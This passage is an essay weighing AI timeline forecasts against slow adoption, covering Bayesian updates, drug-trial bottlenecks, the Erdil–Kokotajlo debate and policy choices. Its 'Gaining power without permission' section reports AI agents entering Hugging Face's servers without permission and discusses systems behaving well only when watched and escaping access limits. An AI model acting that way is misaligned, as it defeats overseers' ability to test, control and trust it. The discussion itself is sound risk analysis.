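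This reverses an argument Patel made less than a year earlier. In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. This year's mathematical results and evidence that AI is speeding up AI research changed Patel's mind, while AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs had little influence.

Cindy Wu objects that researchers must first turn a vague goal into a measurement that a model can't cheat on, and that this is most of the work. Patel replies that good measurements exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would test learning fairly directly. But a model could become very good at new games and still be slow to learn what a particular employer wants, so Wu's objection has some force.

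### An example with invented numbers

Slow adoption is evidence that general intelligence is far off only to the extent that slow adoption is more likely in that case than if general intelligence is near. By Bayes' rule, the updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of these two likelihoods.

Suppose "near" means within five years and "distant" means later, and that two people start out thinking each is equally likely. One agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow whatever AI can do. The other agrees with Patel's 2025 view that firms quickly adopt AI that can do the work. All the numbers in this table are invented:

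| | Adoption is slow regardless | Capable AI spreads fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow adoption today if general intelligence is near | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of slow adoption today if it is distant | 95% | 90% |
| Ratio in favor of "distant" | 1.06 | 3 |
| New belief that it is distant (was 50%) | 51% | 75% |

The same news barely changes one person's mind but changes the other's considerably. The 30 percent in the last column also depends on an assumption that the original argument leaves out, which is that AI a few years short of general intelligence would spread fast, as well as general intelligence itself. This matters because the earlier kind is the only one anyone could observe today.

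Rapid adoption would be more informative than slow adoption for both people. The first person gave rapid adoption a 10 percent chance if general intelligence is near and a 5 percent chance if it is distant, so seeing it would lower that person's belief in a distant date from 50 to 33 percent. The second person's belief would fall to about 12 percent. So even someone who finds slow adoption unsurprising should pay attention to a surge.

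In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expected the full automation of remote work to take about 20 years. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil now gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Moving someone from 50 to 20 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as likely to be seen if the prediction is false as if it is true. One piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would move them most of the way, but with a ratio of 1.06, it would take about 26 independent pieces.

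People can also count the same evidence twice. Agents' failures at open-ended work are probably one cause of slow adoption, so someone who already expects general intelligence to arrive later because of those failures shouldn't also count slow adoption in full.

### Why present ability is a poor guide to the time remaining

People can agree about today's AI and still disagree about when general intelligence will arrive. Kokotajlo replied to Patel's June 2025 essay that he saw things in basically the same way. But he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a human by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected automated coding to speed up AI research.

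Steady progress can also have sudden results. *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andy Jones, who writes that chess computers improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. According to Jones, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 percent ten years later. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because at 50 points a year a swing that large would take about 15 years. In ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would fall from about 81 to 19 percent. But Jones's point holds, since either change is abrupt compared with 40 years of steady improvement.

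Usefulness at work can have a similar threshold. Suppose a company will let an agent handle refunds unsupervised only if it makes mistakes in at most one case in 1,000, and agents now make mistakes in one in ten. If the error rate halves every year, the company will wait nearly seven years. If it halves every three months, the wait will be 20 months. In both cases, a survey would find no unsupervised use until the error rate reached the threshold.

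A skeptic can fairly reply that companies differ in how many errors they will accept. If general intelligence were only a year or two away, AI should already be good enough for many companies that tolerate more errors, and its use across the economy should be climbing steeply. This is the best reason to treat slow adoption as some evidence that general intelligence is far off. The argument is weaker if most jobs depend on the same missing ability, because many of them could then become automatable at about the same time. Patel predicted in June 2025 that solving continual learning would suddenly make models much more valuable, but he also expected AI companies to release a flawed early version first, which would give everyone some warning.

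Lists of what AI can do now also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI (2025) pointed out that someone extrapolating from the AI of a decade earlier would have missed question answering, programming and mathematics. It expected the next decade to bring changes just as large, and criticized Acemoglu's productivity estimate for the same kind of extrapolation. The criticism is fair, but nobody can work out when a particular ability will arrive just from the possibility of unforeseen ones.

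AI companies can also benefit from their models long before other firms do. Patel reports that the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. National surveys can hardly detect such a change, because even 10,000 AI researchers using agents all day would be less than 0.01 percent of American workers. Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that very capable AI might also leave little trace in economic statistics if it at first cost more than the workers it would replace, or if governments kept it for themselves.

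Mowshowitz therefore treats the time until an AI system has a given ability and the time until it affects the physical world as separate forecasts. Adoption data are direct evidence about the second, but using them to estimate the first requires assumptions about how quickly people would use the ability if they had it.

### Which patterns of adoption would favor each side?

Adoption data measure how much people rely on AI now, and they are strong evidence against the claim that it can already do most jobs. To learn why people don't rely on it more, researchers need to compare users who face different obstacles, because a national average combines hospitals that aren't allowed to use a good product with small businesses that tried it and found it useless.

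| Pattern | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Start-ups hand whole jobs to AI, but hospitals and banks don't | AI is capable, and institutions are slow |
| Start-ups and AI companies keep hiring people for those jobs through several generations of models | AI lacks important abilities, and general intelligence is probably further off |
| Unsupervised use spreads from programming to jobs where little of the knowledge is written down | AI is learning on the job, and general intelligence is probably nearer |

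The first of these patterns would support Narayanan and Kapoor but weaken the case for a distant date, so it would divide the skeptics. The second would revive Patel's 2025 argument, because start-ups have few of the obstacles that delay a large company. A rise in the share of firms that use AI for something would not distinguish between these arguments. It would be more informative if businesses like Patel's, which want to use AI and are free to do so, stopped hiring video editors.

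## Could far more capable AI overcome the bottlenecks?

Far more capable AI could probably remove many of the obstacles that slow AI's spread today, but some would still take years. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think the remaining obstacles will matter much less than the pair expect. The most direct reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander wrote with co-authors from *AI 2027*. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), by the blogger oliviahelens, makes an overlapping case with newer examples.

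### A drug that takes ten years

Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and another seven for trials, approval and everything else. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, that stage takes 11 days, but the total only falls from ten years to about seven. Even instant discovery would make the whole process just 1.4 times as fast.

If AI speeds up steps that take a share *p* of a process's original time by a factor of *s*, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). A tenfold speedup is possible only if those steps take at least 90 percent of the original time.

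Kapoor and colleagues call finding such a bottleneck only the "starting point" of the analysis, because people may be able to shorten it. How much they can shorten it depends on what causes the delay. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Cause of the delay | Now | Modest reform | Ambitious reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: waiting to see how patients respond | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years |
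| Rules: required reviews, and trials that must run in sequence | 2 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Habit: slow recruitment, contracts and paperwork | 2 years | 1 year | 0.3 years |
| Total | 7 years | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |

Habit is probably the easiest to change. An AI system could search hospital records for suitable patients and draft the paperwork, if hospitals let it see the records.

Rules can change quickly when governments want them to. British and American regulators authorized their first coronavirus vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped stages they normally run one after another, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. But the trials also finished early because the virus spread so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. Trials for most diseases can't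 produce results that quickly, and regulators often ask for long trials because some side effects appear late.

Biology is the hardest to speed up. The AI Futures Project argues that supposed speed limits on learning from the real world mostly reflect poor data efficiency, meaning that today's AI learns little from each example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades, and the project sees no reason for AI to remain worse than people at this. The comparison leaves out the years teenagers spend learning to see and move before their first lesson. Still, a more efficient learner might need fewer patients in a trial, but it couldn't directly observe in one year whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five. To find out sooner, it would need an early sign, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicts the later outcome, and researchers would have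 to check that sign against what happened to real patients.

The calculation also measures only the wait for one drug and leaves out how many drugs arrive each year. If better drug design raised the success rate of drugs entering trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many useful drugs. AI could therefore improve medicine a great deal without shortening any trials, although patients would still have to wait seven years for the first benefits.

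### AI as a worker that installs itself

Epic's sepsis alarm reached doctors only after a hospital had bought it, connected it to patient records and trained its staff. The AI Futures Project argues that language models avoid most of these steps because they are general and somewhat humanlike, so lawyers can consult one much as they would a paralegal. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement.

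Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently, citing an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Many more used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing their notes. The two surveys probably had different respondents and different definitions of a clinical decision. Even the higher figure shows only that AI can quickly become an adviser, since the doctors still made the decisions.

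A more capable system could also help install itself by writing the software that connects it to a company's records and teaching the staff to use it. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do this kind of work. This bottleneck consists largely of skilled computer work, so better AI should reduce it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that earlier software has already made the steps AI speeds up fairly efficient, so those steps are seldom what holds an organization back. The remaining bottlenecks are often legal requirements or decisions that several departments have to agree on. This is a good answer for AI that does part of a job, but a weaker one for AI that could do the whole job, including the negotiations between departments. Even that AI would need somebody's authority to settle those negotiations.

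*AI is Not Normal Technology* challenges the comparison with electricity on the grounds that earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI imitates the thinking. The author therefore sees slow adoption as evidence about institutions, with little bearing on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, because their forecast is about institutions. The author also concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. The objection is a good reason not to rely on electricity's timetable, but it doesn't provide another one.

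The essay also uses chess to question whether people will remain useful as supervisors. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for about two decades that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By around 2013, according to the essay, the person no longer helped. Companies might likewise drop human reviewers once they only add delay. Chess is an easy case, however, because everyone can see who won and nobody is liable for a bad move. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge partly so that someone is responsible for mistakes.

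### New firms that bypass slow ones

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 an update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. Grok's developer took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

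This is a fair reply to anyone who expects all companies to be careful. But X could take the risk because it didn't need a regulator's approval, and few of its users stood to lose much from a bad answer. A hospital that took the same risk with a treatment system could face lawsuits and lose its license.

The argument is stronger for new firms. Entrepreneurs could build companies around AI from the start and take customers from firms that won't change, so nobody would have to persuade the older firms to reorganize. A newcomer that starts with 1 percent of a market and doubles its share every year would have more than half of it within six years. This could happen quite fast in translation, bookkeeping or software, where customers can switch easily and a newcomer needs little equipment.

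But new firms can't bypass external obstacles. An AI-run drug company would need the same trials as its competitors, and an AI-run law firm would face the same judges. Waymo didn't have to convince taxi companies to change, but it still needed permits and years of testing.

AI-run firms would also need computers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Some very large data centers take longer. Meta's Hyperion project has a lead time of four to five years, though Crusoe planned to expand its smaller site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction. These delays limit how many AI workers the world can run, unless better software lets each chip do much more.

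### Gaining power without permission

Most arguments about bottlenecks assume that AI's impact depends on how quickly people adopt it. The AI Futures Project says its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and doesn't need hospitals or factories to move quickly. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products, so they could automate their research while the rest of the economy barely changed. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to help persuade officials to cut red tape.

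The project cites $800 million in American defense contracts with four AI companies and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. These figures show interest and frequent use, but not that officials are handing over decisions. The project's objection to leaving out the military is more persuasive. American forces depend on civilian companies for their most advanced AI, so fear of a military rival could discourage the government from restraining those companies.

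A system might also take power nobody had given it. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking privately, thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that people had little chance of controlling. If so, slow learning from customers and workplaces would offer little protection.

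In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a dangerous system would fail earlier tests. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations would give a system more important work only after it had behaved well on less important work. Some systems might behave well only while people were watching, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internal workings, and better AI can help detect deception as well as commit it.

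This answer works well against clumsy systems but less well against a system that recognizes when it is being tested, which is the case that worries the critics. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to defending against a national intelligence agency. Ordinary precautions stop ordinary criminals, but an agency such as the CIA also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. By this comparison, limiting what an AI system can access helps while its abilities are close to human, but isn't enough once it can outwit the people who set the limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that governments already use AI for consequential work, and that companies racing each other have a reason to release systems that still make errors.

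OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission, so this concern is no longer purely theoretical. Taking over a country would be vastly harder, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate is a personal judgment. But the fact that hospitals are slow to buy software doesn't rebut the concern.

A system could also gain influence by predicting events or persuading people, the two tasks Narayanan and Kapoor chose to test their view. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that language models have passed the median public forecaster, and that the Forecasting Research Institute projects they will match superforecasters by mid-2027. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents. It argues that these results are already proving Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions false. That conclusion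 is premature, because passing the median forecaster falls short of beating a trained team, and winning a debate isn't the same as persuading someone to act against their own interests.

### The debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo debated these questions on Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

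Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Each generation of AI uses those resources more efficiently, and the gains continue long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. He expects current weaknesses, such as poor data efficiency, to disappear fairly soon afterward. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough for such confidence.

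Erdil gave the reasons in an April 2025 essay. Experiments need computing power and data as well as ideas, so millions of additional AI researchers would soon run short of chips. Many improvements work only in very large models, which makes them expensive to discover. A researcher's job is also messy, so automating it may not be much easier than automating other office work. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate much of the economy before AI progress sped up dramatically, because that automation would pay for more chips and provide more data.

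The essay also explains why Erdil's dates are late. Erdil estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and asked when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. Revenue would have to double about seven times, which would take seven years at one doubling a year, but Erdil expected growth to slow by around 30 percent with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years and the seventh takes 8.5, for a total of 26. A separate estimate, based on when the world's AI chips would have more computing power than all human brains combined, gave about 20 years.

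Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. The 2025 essay implied about 2045 for remote work alone, so Erdil's forecast has moved at least five years earlier. Erdil's view on software has changed more. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 10 percent chance of a tenfold software-driven acceleration within a decade, and now gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-only singularity within three years.

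Someone with a median of 2040 can also worry a lot about the next few years. Erdil gives full automation by 2040 a 50% chance. If an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation by 2040, about 20 of those 50 percentage points come from the chance of that early explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

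Their predictions for 2027 should soon help show whose view is more accurate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What both sides signed

Narayanan and Kapoor had already found much to agree on with three of *AI 2027*'s authors, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

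The statement depends heavily on the term "strong AGI". The signatories use it for AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and cheaper. Their main forecasts came with conditions:

| What they agreed | Conditions and remaining differences |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI | The *AI 2027* authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
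| Strong AGI would not be normal if people built and deployed it within a decade | Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors expect a fix probably within ten years; Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much longer wait |
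| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | The *AI 2027* authors expect it to matter far more soon afterward |

The second row describes how Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis could fail. They believe that strong AGI can't emerge from a laboratory alone, because it would need feedback from the real world, and that this would limit the pace. The signatories agree that if companies nevertheless build and deploy strong AGI by 2035, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. This test is much clearer than anything in the original essay, though people could still argue about whether a particular system qualified.

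The forecasts quickly became outdated. In Asterisk, all five signatories expect that AI still won't independently discover new science in early 2029. This year's AI results in mathematics already put that in doubt, depending on how much human guidance "independently" allows. Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027, so he can no longer think strong AGI will probably arrive after 2028.

The signatories' policy proposals don't depend on these dates. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They also called for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They thought that the spread of AI through the economy was generally good but that a secret intelligence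 explosion would be dangerous, and they wanted governments to watch for one.

### Planning for the faster case

Williams argues that skeptics who accept that the faster view may be right should give that possibility heavy weight in collective decisions. Erdil, for example, sees a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which would justify considerable preparation.

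Whether a restriction on AI is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the faster view is to be right. Suppose the restriction brings a benefit *B* if that view is right and does harm *C* if AI is a normal technology. If the faster view has probability *p*, the restriction is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit has to be more than four times the harm when *p* is 20 percent, but only larger than the harm when *p* is 50 percent. If the benefit is keeping control of civilization, it could easily be large enough in both cases.

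Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding because they think nobody has a sound basis for *p*. Unlike better-understood dangers, they say, AI takeover is a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

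The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, by a factor of ten in one well-known exchange, yet governments rightly prepare for it. It also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who described two camps in the first days of March 2020. One saw the coronavirus spreading exponentially and expected a pandemic, while the other trusted that the world seldom changes so fast. People who waited for certainty lost time they needed. We can't tell from one example how often such alarms come true, and the project mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. But it is right that being unsure of a probability is no reason to treat it as zero.

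Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection concerns *B*. They argue that even if the faster view is right, strict limits on who may build powerful AI could increase the danger by making everyone depend on the same few models. If *B* is negative, the restriction isn't worthwhile, whatever the probability. They also think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project answers that it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It favors rules for the leading companies and treaties between countries, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control.

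The disagreement is therefore narrower than whether to act or wait. Audits and early-warning systems are worthwhile on either view, so skeptics can support them without settling on a probability. A long or open-ended pause is much harder to justify to someone who thinks AI is a normal technology, partly because it could delay useful medicines. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to treating a slowdown as a goal in itself.

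According to Patel, Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would have a stated purpose and a condition for ending, which answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. It would still need inspectors to judge whether a company had met the condition. If a government needs two years to hire and train them, and an intelligence explosion could happen within one, the government has to start before it knows whether the prediction of faster progress is right.
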